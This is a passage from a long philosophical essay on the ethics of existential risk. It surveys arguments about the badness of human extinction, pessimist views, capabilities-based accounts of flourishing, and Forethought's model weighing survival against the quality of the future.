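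Pettigrew also argues that the advice may apply to everyone. In his example, a mountain guide has to decide whether her party of eight should attempt a dangerous stretch. All eight value the summit and fear injury equally, but three would rather turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others and might harm them should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Decisions about extinction affect huge numbers of people, many of them probably risk-averse, so even a donor who is willing to take risks may have to choose as a cautious one would.

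Pettigrew does not claim to have proved that we should hasten extinction, and many readers will take the conclusion as evidence that one of the premises is false. One candidate is Buchak's theory of choice. Suppose Sheila takes a second trip, on which the risky reserve turns out well exactly when the first trip's risky reserve turns out badly. If she chooses the safe reserve both times, she sees 98 species, but choosing the risky one both times would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both trips in advance, she can plan for them together, and under Buchak's theory she should then take both risks.

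One could also reject Pettigrew's assumption that the worst future is exactly as bad as the best is good. If great art and science have value in themselves, a happy civilisation contains an extra good, and a miserable one has no matching extra evil. With enough of this value, even a cautious donor would prefer the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew considers this reply a little ad hoc and out of keeping with a movement that usually accepts whatever the utilitarian calculation implies. That is a fair complaint against someone who adopts the view just to escape his conclusion, but many people believed that art and knowledge matter in themselves long before anyone offered this argument.

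The list of options is also incomplete. A third charity might make permanent tyranny less likely without making extinction more likely. A risk-averse donor would have strong reason to support it, since it would reduce the chance of the outcome they most want to avoid while keeping good futures possible. Among existential risks, that donor would prioritize permanent dystopia over extinction.

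## Reasons to protect humanity that do not count future lives

Someone who thinks that people who never exist have lost nothing can still want humanity to survive. In *The Precipice*, Ord offers five grounds for reducing existential risk, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out:

- The future: a catastrophe could prevent trillions of good lives, and with them beauty and human achievement.
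- The present: it could make people now alive suffer and die.
- The past: earlier generations made enormous sacrifices to build up our knowledge and prosperity, and we may owe it to them to pass these on.
- Civilisational virtue: humanity as a whole does better if it is prudent about its own long-term flourishing.
- Cosmic significance: we may be the only rational agents in the universe.

In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord says he thinks the loss of humanity's future is the greatest reason to protect humanity. But if the other four reasons are strong enough, people who disagree about the value of future lives could still agree on what to do now.

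### Harm to people now alive

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person can object only on their own behalf. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons, because people who are never born have no standpoint from which to object, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a loss to anyone in particular.

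Whether human extinction would be wrong therefore depends on how it happens. A nuclear war would wrong billions of people. A government that secretly sterilised everybody would wrong all those who wanted children. But if everyone alive freely decided to have no children, and the last people were comfortable in their old age, it is hard to see who would be wronged.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that merely possible people have no claims on us. If they are right, contractualists can also object to extinction that happens because people stop having children. But this objection counts future lives, and it raises the awkward question of whether a couple who stop at two children have wronged the third child they could have had.

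Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, thinks living people have a further stake in the future. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another version, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler expects most people to be appalled, even though their own lives would be no shorter. Cancer research would lose much of its point, and he suspects that art, scholarship and perhaps even everyday pleasures would lose some of theirs. If so, our confidence that our lives are worthwhile depends on other people living after we die.

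Scheffler's argument gives the living a reason to object even to a painless end to humanity through childlessness, provided they see it coming. But it rests on a guess about psychology, and a last generation might be more contented than he expects. A catastrophe that nobody foresaw would not spoil anyone's projects in advance, however many it cut short. We also know that humanity won't last forever, and few people worry that the brightening sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. The living seem to need the prospect of a future that extends well beyond their own deaths, but a few thousand years might be enough.

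Scheffler also argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, points out that this gives each generation a reason to preserve what it already cares about, but no reason to want culture to develop further. The quiet world of fair institutions and no new technology would easily satisfy the wish for valued things to last.

### Debts to the dead

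Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that even a unanimous decision to let humanity die out would wrong the dead. Many people in the past gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, and letting humanity die out would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

This is a reason against an ending that Finneron-Burns's contractualism seems to permit, but it isn't clear how strong a reason. The dead made sacrifices for many things, including empires and religions, and most of us don't think we have to keep all of these going. The debt also seems to shrink with time. Someone who plants an orchard for her grandchildren has not wasted her effort if the orchard bears fruit for a thousand years and then dies. By the same reasoning, humanity could eventually have done enough with its inheritance to make the sacrifices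 worthwhile.

### Unfinished work

Knutzen is sceptical about debts to the dead but thinks the past matters in another way. The idea comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and includes unfinished long-term endeavours. Bennett treated this as a personal preference, which Knutzen tries to turn into a reason that other people should recognise.

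The central distinction is between perpetuation-value and progress-value. Something has perpetuation-value if it is good for it to continue, as it may be good for people to go on making art. Something has progress-value if it has a worthwhile goal and it is good to get closer to that goal. Knutzen's main example of progress-value is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. A relay race that lasted several lifetimes would be similar. The early runners would share in the victory even though they died before anyone finished, and if the race were called off halfway, there would be a loss that no individual runner's welfare explains.

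Only some goals give humanity a reason to continue existing. Feeding everyone may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but nobody would be hungry if there were no people. Knutzen therefore thinks that we should pursue justice and relieve poverty if humanity continues, but that finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason for it to continue.

Knutzen's view can reverse the utilitarian's ranking of two futures. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural development, or last a shorter time and fulfil its cultural potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the longer future contains more welfare. The shorter one is more meaningful in Knutzen's sense, which is some reason to choose it. Knutzen doesn't say how much weight this reason should have against welfare.

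One objection is that progress that makes nobody better off is pointless, like people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space when nobody will ever be there to see it. Knutzen replies that science is different because it is organised around something of real value and because people can find meaning in taking part. Someone who believes that only welfare matters won't accept this reply, but that belief is what is in dispute.

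Knutzen's argument would also give no reason to regret humanity's extinction if humanity had finished its worthwhile projects or had never begun any. Knutzen accepts this because the argument is meant to explain only one part of what would be bad about extinction.

### Humanity's worth in itself

Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), argues that we should sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning value for its own sake. The philosopher Fanciullo explains that Frick puts humanity in the same class as wonders of nature, great works of art and cultures. Valuing such a thing properly partly involves being disposed to make sure it survives. Someone who didn't care whether tigers died out, for example, would not really value the species.

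On this view, extinction is a loss even if it harms nobody, so it would be bad if humanity ended because people stopped having children. But the value lies in humanity as a whole and doesn't obviously increase with the number of people. Similarly, someone who loves tigers can want enough of them to secure the species without wanting as many as the planet can hold.

Frick contrasts his answer with the view that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. He also discusses the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher and economist, objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a policy makes living people somewhat worse off and also leads to the birth of some happy people. The births should be neutral, but on some versions of the intuition they cancel the harm to the living,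 so we can no longer say that the policy makes things worse. This is a problem for anyone who relies on neutrality, whatever they think of humanity's final value.

Frick's account leaves open what gives humanity this value. One possible answer is Ord's appeal to our cosmic significance, which depends on whether there is other intelligent life in the universe, and we don't know whether there is. Heyd (2023), in *The End of Humanity*, describes the traditional attitude as holding that our end would be a disaster, especially if there are no other intelligent beings in the universe. Discovering a wise civilisation elsewhere would weaken Ord's reason for protecting humanity, but it wouldn't make human beings any less valuable to one another.

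Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity could explain why extinction is bad. He wants an explanation on which extinction is terrible if it prevents a utopia, but not if it prevents a dystopia. Utilitarians can't always provide one, because a large enough dystopia may contain more happiness on balance than a small utopia. The comparison with tigers has trouble here too, because we seem to have some reason to preserve humanity even in a permanent dystopia if it is worth preserving simply as a species. But if humanity's value lies in people thinking and choosing freely, a dystopia may destroy most of that value while everyone is still alive.

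The same choice affects how we judge posthuman successors. Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the word in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. Ord sometimes writes of "humanity or our rightful heirs", and allows that these heirs might be digital beings, so long as they could fulfil our potential. Such heirs might preserve everything of value if what matters is reason. But if it is the biological species that matters, their arrival could be the loss Frick argues we should prevent.

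### A Thomist argument

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, applies the ethics of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, to existential risk. He focuses on cases in which humanity causes its own extinction and leaves no intelligent successor, and he finds three objections to such an extinction.

Aquinas thought that we learn God's plan for us partly from our natural inclinations, and one of these is to have and raise children. Individuals may remain celibate, because the duty to continue the species falls on humanity as a whole. If we drove ourselves extinct, we would permanently fail in this duty and lose the chance to fulfil any other human purpose.

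Riedener's next objection concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest of sins. Pride in this sense means reaching for powers that belong to God, including power over life and death. If humanity were destroyed, the most likely cause would be a technology it wrongly believed it could control, and the result would be a decision about life and death on an enormous scale.

The remaining objection to human extinction is that, for Aquinas, only humans and angels are made in God's image. A utilitarian sees a difference of degree between a world of flourishing societies and a world containing one lizard enjoying the sun, but Aquinas sees a difference in kind. In his view, our extinction would remove the most valuable part of the physical creation.

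A believer might reply that God would not let humanity go extinct. Riedener answers that Christians who trust in providence still check their brakes. A believer might also say that nobody intends extinction, and Aquinas does allow people to cause some harms that they foresee but don't intend. But he requires the harm to be proportionate to the good they seek, and he blames people who kill by failing to take due care.

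Riedener's boldest claim is that famine relief does not take priority over avoiding self-inflicted extinction, even though Christians may favour those close to them when they give to charity. He argues that avoiding such an extinction is a negative duty, like the duty not to kill, and that generosity elsewhere can't make up for breaking it. Nor does the duty weaken with time. He adds that it has limits a utilitarian would not accept. For example, a Thomist may not kill an innocent scientist to make the world safer.

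If this argument works, it gives existential risk very high priority without counting future lives. It is less secure as a guide to what a particular person should do. Riedener writes about what humanity owes as a collective, and someone who has never built a dangerous technology is not obviously breaking a negative duty by giving to famine relief instead. The test of proportion also brings back some of the weighing he wants to exclude, because nearly every powerful technology has some risks and some benefits. He leaves open whether humanity would betray its purpose or fulfil it by becoming a non-human intelligence.

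### Whether a civilisation can be imprudent

Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old, so it is a fifth of the way through its life. Humanity is strong enough to get into serious trouble and pays almost no attention to its future. Governments seldom look more than two election cycles ahead, which he compares to a person planning only eight hours ahead.

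Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, uses work on the virtues of groups to defend calling a civilisation impatient, even though it has no mind. On the simplest account, a group has a virtue if most of its members do. Sandberg finds it more promising to say that a group's virtue can depend on how it is organised. The scientific community, for example, can correct errors that its individual members are too biased to notice.

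Sandberg draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who holds that a group is virtuous only if its members commit themselves to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. A market may make everyone richer, but it isn't generous, because nobody in it has to be aiming at that. Humanity's response to environmental damage comes closer to being virtuous. Scientists noticed the dangers, activists publicised them, and governments negotiated treaties and passed laws.

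Another objection is that history follows general laws regardless of what individuals do, much as the pressure of a gas doesn't depend on any one molecule. If so, humanity as a whole never chooses anything and can't be blamed. Sandberg replies that small groups sometimes change the whole system, as the people who designed the postwar monetary order at Bretton Woods in 1944 did. Even so, he doubts humanity's present capacity to govern itself, because it has few ways to control what states do. He thinks humanity might become a true agent later.

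Until then, talk of virtue may be better used to diagnose what is wrong than to assign blame, and Ord allows for that reading. It also draws attention to dangers that did no harm only because of luck, which the other grounds tend to miss. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and the political officer agreed. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Ord notes that nobody was killed. If we count only the harm done, there is little to regret, but a person who survived by that kind of luck would have good reason to change how they lived.

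The appeal to prudence still depends partly on future lives. In the passage Sandberg quotes, Ord defines the group agent as "all of us over all time", so the interests that humanity neglects are largely those of people not yet born. Sandberg also points out that a patient civilisation may leave its living members worse off. Prudence favours survival only if the future is likely to be good, which some people deny.

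### Why this does not add up to strong longtermism

Most of these arguments imply that it would be bad for humanity to end soon. Strong longtermists need a much stronger conclusion, and a rough calculation shows how much stronger.

Suppose the eight billion people now alive would lose an average of forty years each if humanity went extinct, or 3.2 × 10^11 years in total. If the best health charities save a year of life for $100, a donor who counts only people alive today should pay up to $320 billion to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would justify far more spending on safety than most governments have considered. But the same donor should pay at most $320,000 for a cut of one millionth of a percentage point, while someone who counts 10^16 future lives, each a century long, should pay up to a trillion dollars for the same cut.

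A contractualist may not be willing to pay even the smaller sum. That cut in risk lowers each living person's chance of death by one in a hundred million, roughly the risk of driving a couple of miles. If complaints don't add up across people, a child who will die of malaria without treatment has a far stronger complaint than any of them.

Strong longtermists also care how large the surviving future is, but the other grounds for protecting humanity give little reason to care about its size. Few philosophers who defend these grounds discuss space settlement at length, so most entries in this table are inferences from their premises.

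| Ground | A much larger population | Settling space | Posthuman successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the living | No reason for it | Only if it makes living people safer | No objection unless the living suffer by it |
| Meaning in present lives | No reason for it | As insurance | Welcome only if they carry on what we value |
| Debts to the dead | No reason for it | As insurance | Acceptable if they make good use of the inheritance |
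| Unfinished work | Only if it helps the work | Where the work requires it | Perhaps acceptable if they take up the work |
| Humanity's worth in itself | Only enough to be secure | As insurance | Depends on what "humanity" means |
| Thomist duties | Only enough to continue the species | As insurance | Left open |
| Civilisational virtue | No reason for it | When it is prudent | Depends on whether they count as the same civilisation |

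Concern for people alive today can even favour taking risks. Bostrom describes a utilitarian who would accept them to get life-extending technology before these people die of old age.

### Views on which extinction would not be bad

Some people accept the procreation asymmetry, on which it is bad to create a person whose life is not worth living but not good to create one whose life is. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how this view can imply that a peaceful extinction, perhaps through sterilisation coordinated across the world, would be a good thing. If humanity continues, some future people will certainly have miserable lives, and on this view the happy lives can't make up for them. Even if only one life in ten thousand is miserable, a future with 10^16 people would contain a trillion miserable lives.

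In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the South African philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He reasons that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He wants humanity to die out by no longer having children, and doesn't recommend killing anyone.

The philosopher Todd May argued in the *New York Times* in 2018 that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also make the world better, because of what we do to animals. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, many after short lives in cramped sheds, and destroy the habitats of many more. The critic Adam Kirsch has written a short book on environmentalists and transhumanists who accept the end of humanity. According to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, he finds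 it hard to refute the thought that we will die out some day anyway. But this proves very little, since it matters when a person dies even though everyone dies eventually.

The review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how even a duty-based ethics might count against survival. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. If we deflect an asteroid that would destroy all life, we are in a way causally responsible for the miserable lives that follow, whereas if we do nothing, we merely allow everyone to die. This seems to stretch responsibility too far, since firefighters who save a town are not to blame for its later unhappy marriages.

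One of Ord's two replies to those who think extinction would be good is that our descendants might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. The reviewer answers that this is only a chance, and that many people would object to creating miserable lives to take it. The reply is more persuasive when applied to wild animals on Earth, which would go on starving and being eaten alive after humans went extinct. No other species can help them, although it is far from certain that we will.

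Ord's other reply is that we might be wrong about the asymmetry, and if we survive we can still choose a peaceful extinction later, whereas extinction can't be undone. The reviewer points out that survival also risks lock-in, an event after which some values or institutions can no longer realistically be changed. That could leave us in a terrible future with no way out. So wanting to keep our options open is a reason to survive only if we are more likely to keep the choice than to lose it through lock-in.

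Some researchers answer the pessimists by estimating whether the future will be good on balance. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* adds up good and bad lives, and nearly all the value in its estimate comes from scenarios in which our descendants settle space. This may reassure a total utilitarian who fears that suffering will outweigh happiness, but it can't persuade someone who accepts the asymmetry, because that person doesn't count the happy lives.

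In practice, the pessimists can justify less than their theories suggest. Living people have strong complaints against anyone who would kill them or sterilise them by force, and there is no realistic prospect that all eight billion will agree to have no children. Someone who wants fewer miserable lives would do better to work on preventing the worst futures. They would have many allies, since the reviewer thinks that people with different ethical views agree more widely about the importance of avoiding a permanent dystopia than about reducing existential risk as a whole. Ethical disagreement can therefore change which risks come first. The reviewer suggests that artificial intelligence carries a proportionately higher risk of permanent dystopia than the other threats do, which would make it a higher priority even for people who don't mind if humanity dies out peacefully.

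## Human flourishing as the foundation

People who disagree about whether extinction would be bad mostly agree that some futures in which humanity survives would be terrible. That suggests starting from how well people live and asking which events would permanently stop them from living well. Writers who take this approach talk about flourishing, a word with two uses. In moral philosophy it usually means a human life that is good in all respects, including health, friendship, understanding and freedom. In recent work by William MacAskill and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, it means the value of the whole future if humanity survives. Someone can accept either idea without the other.

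### What a good life contains

Aristotle asked in the *Nicomachean Ethics* what human beings characteristically do, and answered that they act on reasons. To live well is to do this well, with courage, fairness and good judgement, over a complete life. Besides good character, a person needs friends, health and some money, so Aristotle rejected the claim that a good man being tortured is happy. He also thought flourishing was an activity, so a drug that made people feel wonderful while they did nothing would not provide it.

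Many modern philosophers keep Aristotle's idea that a good life has several parts but drop his theory of human nature. On an objective list view, knowledge, friendship, the appreciation of beauty and similar goods make a life better in themselves. Hedonists count only how experiences feel, and preference-satisfactionists only whether people get what they want. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that these views rarely conflict today, because money, education and health improve lives on all of them. They would conflict in a civilisation that could design minds. Such a civilisation could fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. A hedonist could regard this future as close to ideal, while someone with an objective list view could think it had lost almost everything of value.

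The capabilities approach asks what people are able to do and be. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher who introduced it in a 1979 lecture, notes that someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving. The difference is that the person who fasts could eat. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who draws on Aristotle, has turned the approach into a list of ten capabilities that every society should guarantee:

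- living a life of normal length
- having good health, with enough food and shelter
- moving about freely and being safe from violence
- using one's senses, imagination and mind, with the education this takes
- loving, grieving and forming attachments
- working out what is good and planning one's own life
- living with others as an equal
- living in relation to animals, plants and nature
- playing
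- having a say in politics, holding property and finding work

Nussbaum sets a minimum level for each capability. A society that leaves some people below any of these levels is to that extent unjust, and it can't make up for this by giving them more of something else, such as good healthcare in place of a vote.

Sen has repeatedly refused to fix such a list. He accepts lists for particular purposes, and he helped design the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. But he thinks people should choose and weigh capabilities through public discussion, and that their choices will change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic health and elementary schooling. An Indian list today should also include internet access, which nobody could have listed in 1947. Nussbaum objects that without a list, there is no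 way to distinguish important freedoms from trivial or harmful ones, such as a factory owner's freedom to pollute.

This dispute matters more for existential risk than for development policy. A government that chooses a poor list of capabilities can revise it, but a list that defines existential catastrophe has to apply to societies thousands of years from now, whose members can't take part in the discussion. We can at least check whether a society meets Nussbaum's minimum levels. On Sen's view, it may be safer to protect people's ability to keep revising their own list.

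### From a person to a species

Humanity does not have a childhood, friends or a plan of life, so we can't simply apply an account of a good human life to the species. We could say that humanity flourishes when everyone reaches Nussbaum's minimum levels of capability, when the average life is good, or when the total amount of good living is as large as possible. We could also include things that only groups can have, such as a language, a body of science or a working legal system.

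Aristotle thought it finer to secure the good of a city than that of one person, but he did not think a larger city was always better. He said that ten people are too few to make a city, and that a hundred thousand are too many because citizens have to know one another well enough to govern together. Someone who thinks this way about humanity will care whether its institutions work and will not value numbers for their own sake. Aristotle gives no direct guidance on extinction because he believed that species are eternal.

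Three futures show what the capabilities approach adds and where its limits are. The people of the quiet world could meet all of Nussbaum's minimum levels, so the approach gives no reason to call their world a catastrophe, although Bostrom's typology counts it as one. A permanent dictatorship that keeps its subjects fed, healthy and entertained clearly fails to meet those levels, because nobody has a say in politics and few can plan their own lives. In the comfortable, childless ending that Finneron-Burns's contractualism seems to permit, nobody falls below any minimum level, because the last people meet them all and no one lives after them.

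So this approach is better at explaining why some kinds of survival are terrible than why extinction is. To object to the childless ending, its defenders need a further premise, such as Scheffler's claim that our own lives go worse if nobody will come after us. Aristotle similarly remarks that it would be odd if our descendants' fortunes made no difference to how well our lives had gone, though he thought the difference was small.

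### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill avoids this difficulty because he defines flourishing for the whole future from the start. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he divides the task of improving the long-run future into two parts. Surviving, or S, is the probability of getting through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future nearly worthless. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F.

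MacAskill suggests an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best one, which he says is close to what he believes. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best one. Removing all the risk without changing quality would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Perfecting quality without changing the risk would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. On these figures, raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending all existential risk this century.

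The ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), which is greater than one whenever S is greater than F. The table gives some other cases.

| Chance of surviving | Quality if we survive | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
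| 10% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The last row describes someone who thinks we will probably not survive but expects a fairly good future if we do. For that person, survival matters nine times as much. MacAskill acknowledges in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument fails for people who think the risk is very high. He cites much lower estimates, including extinction risks of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of people with strong forecasting records.

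### What the result depends on

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement that MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, sets out the assumptions behind the model. The model assigns a value of zero to the extinction of all Earth-originating life and a value of one to the best feasible future, which is better than 99.99% of the futures we might get. Any outcome within a tenth of a percentage point of zero counts as failing to survive, even if some people live through it. The model also ignores the value of anything before 2100, on the longtermist ground that nearly all the value lies later, and it treats survival after this century as something we cannot affect.

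The authors also assume that F is positive. If we expected more bad than good in a future where humanity survives, removing the risk of extinction would make things worse, and only the other project, improving quality, would be worth pursuing.

They accept that S and F may not be independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would reach 19% of the best future. A badly run one has a 38% risk and would reach only 1%. The averages are a 20% risk and 10% quality, as before. But if we prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the future we saved has an expected quality of only 1.9%. Work on survival is then worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

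None of this shows how much anyone can achieve. A figure of 0.72 for perfecting the future is of little use to a donor if no available project would improve the future by even a thousandth of that. MacAskill thinks this is the strongest objection to his view, and it is why he claims only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but settling the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems would require persuading many other governments, some of them against their own interests. On the other hand, most people strongly want not to die, so funding for survival should grow as the dangers become obvious, whereas hardly anyone cares much about preventing moral mistakes thousands of years from now. The supplement includes a guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than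 work on survival.

Much also depends on the 10% figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a low figure partly by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future of happy, free clones may be worth little because it lacks diversity. They compare it to a life that is going well in every way except for chronic pain. If we draw five such factors independently and at random between zero and one, their average product is about 0.03, while one future in a thousand reaches about 0.48. The average future is therefore worth around 6.5% of an excellent one.

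This resembles Nussbaum's view that plenty of one capability can't make up for the lack of another, so a many-sided view of the good life gives some support to a low F. But F is low mostly because the factors are multiplied. If we average the same five factors instead, the average future scores 0.5 and the top one in a thousand scores about 0.87, which makes the average future worth 58% of an excellent one. With an 80% chance of survival, the ratio between the two problems drops from 36 to about 3. The random draws also leave out the possibility that people will aim for a good future and achieve it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) illustrates this with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but such machines are common because people set out to build them.

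### The world government case

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses the same distinction to evaluate particular actions. The target is Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Let P be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe if we take some action, and K the expected value of the future if we take it and avoid catastrophe. P₀ and K₀ are the same quantities for a baseline in which we waste the time or money. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action gains

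(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In the paper's main example, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation at every later time by 5%. If the future without it is worth 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. The world government therefore makes things worse, although Maxipok implies we should create it. It would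 be worth creating only if it removed a risk above 5%.

The arithmetic is sound, and it shows that making humanity safer can be a mistake even for someone who cares only about the long run. It is less useful for judging real proposals for world government, because most of the disagreement would be about things the 5% figure doesn't show. A 1% risk to eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and someone who gives priority to the living might accept a large loss of diversity to prevent them. Someone who follows Nussbaum would ask whether people still had a real say in politics under the new government, because if they didn't, describing the loss as 5% would leave out the injustice.

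The formula also shows that each kind of work is worth more when the other succeeds. In MacAskill's example, perfecting survival alone gains 0.02 and perfecting quality alone gains 0.72, but doing both gains 0.92, which is 0.18 more than the two separate gains combined. Once the future is as good as it can be, removing the 20% risk is worth 0.2, ten times as much as before. Making the future better is therefore a reason to spend more on keeping it safe.

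A defender of Maxipok could reply that futures come in only two kinds, very good ones and nearly worthless ones. If so, we can only shift probability from the bad kind to the good kind, and trajectory impact hardly matters. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide in this way. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy and doubts it because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If groups that use their share well control a third of space, the future might reach about a third of its possible value, and giving them slightly more influence beforehand would raise that fraction. The division matters in the long run only if it lasts, which depends on how easily later generations could undo it.

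### Common-sense utopia

The best case for Dichotomy starts from a future that most people would be delighted to get, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it, join a wide range of cultures, and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

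If a common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible future, F is easier to raise than MacAskill thinks, and survival may be most of what we need. On a view that adds up well-being without limit, however, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value available, because our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On that view, we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise, though almost nobody would accept that gamble.

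One way to avoid this conclusion is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose we measure total well-being in common-sense utopias, call it x, and set the value of the future at x/(x + 1). One utopia is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and a million are worth almost 1. Since a single common-sense utopia already has half the maximum value, it would be foolish to risk it for a 0.001% chance of any better outcome.

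Forethought argues that this solution is much harder to make work than it looks. The limit has to be low enough for most good futures to come near it, but not so low that the world has nearly reached it already. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the value of what we do depends on how well distant aliens and the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant. A universe-wide limit may also make no difference to our choices, because if a million utopias' worth of good already exists elsewhere, adding ten more is worth almost exactly ten times as much as adding one. Tarsney and Thomas's argument about average utilitarianism similarly relies on a large background population.

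We could instead limit only the value that humanity adds, but then we have to decide how to combine good and bad. If we apply the limit to each separately, a civilisation spread over 10²² star systems gets nearly 1 for its good lives. But if just one of those systems is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good, the civilisation loses 0.5, about half its value. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a universe with millions of galaxies of misery and just enough happiness to balance them has a value of zero. Adding one happy star system raises that to 0.5, the same as a common-sense utopia.

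It is also hard to believe that badness has a limit. A world of people in agony seems about ten times worse if it is ten times larger. But if goodness has a low limit and badness has none, then even a one in 10²² chance that our descendants fill the reachable universe with misery would make human survival bad in expectation. A view meant to defend the priority of survival would then imply that extinction is better.

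These are serious objections to every formula proposed so far. They are weaker objections to the belief that common-sense utopia would be a great success, because someone can believe that without having a formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles. If a future is worth 10% of the best, then on their definition we should swap it for an 11% chance of the best and an 89% chance of extinction. They consider only views on which we can compare any two prospects and which obey the usual rules for comparing gambles, and they acknowledge that some moral views don't fit. A follower of Nussbaum may well refuse the swap, because the people in the utopia have a claim not to have their future gambled for a better one. Such a person can't use the factor of 36, because without such comparisons there is no F to put into the model.

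The extraordinary heights that experience might reach do not settle the matter either. In one preliminary survey that Forethought cites, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical intensity of light and sound, and pleasure may work the same way. The question is even harder on an objective list theory of wellbeing, because nobody knows how to find out whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty would be a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right.

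### Two kinds of existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord coined "existential hope" in 2015 as the counterpart of existential risk. It is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, a large jump in the expected value of the future. They think at least one has probably happened already, when life began on Earth. The appearance of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others, if they were not inevitable. They also say that people who try to make the world better prepared for whatever comes, rather than avert specific threats, are working to increase existential hope.

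On MacAskill's figures, if the future is now worth 0.08 out of a possible 1, a catastrophe can take away at most 0.08, while good fortune could add as much as 0.92. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave "value" open, so their existential hope could just as well be for happiness machines as for a world of free citizens.

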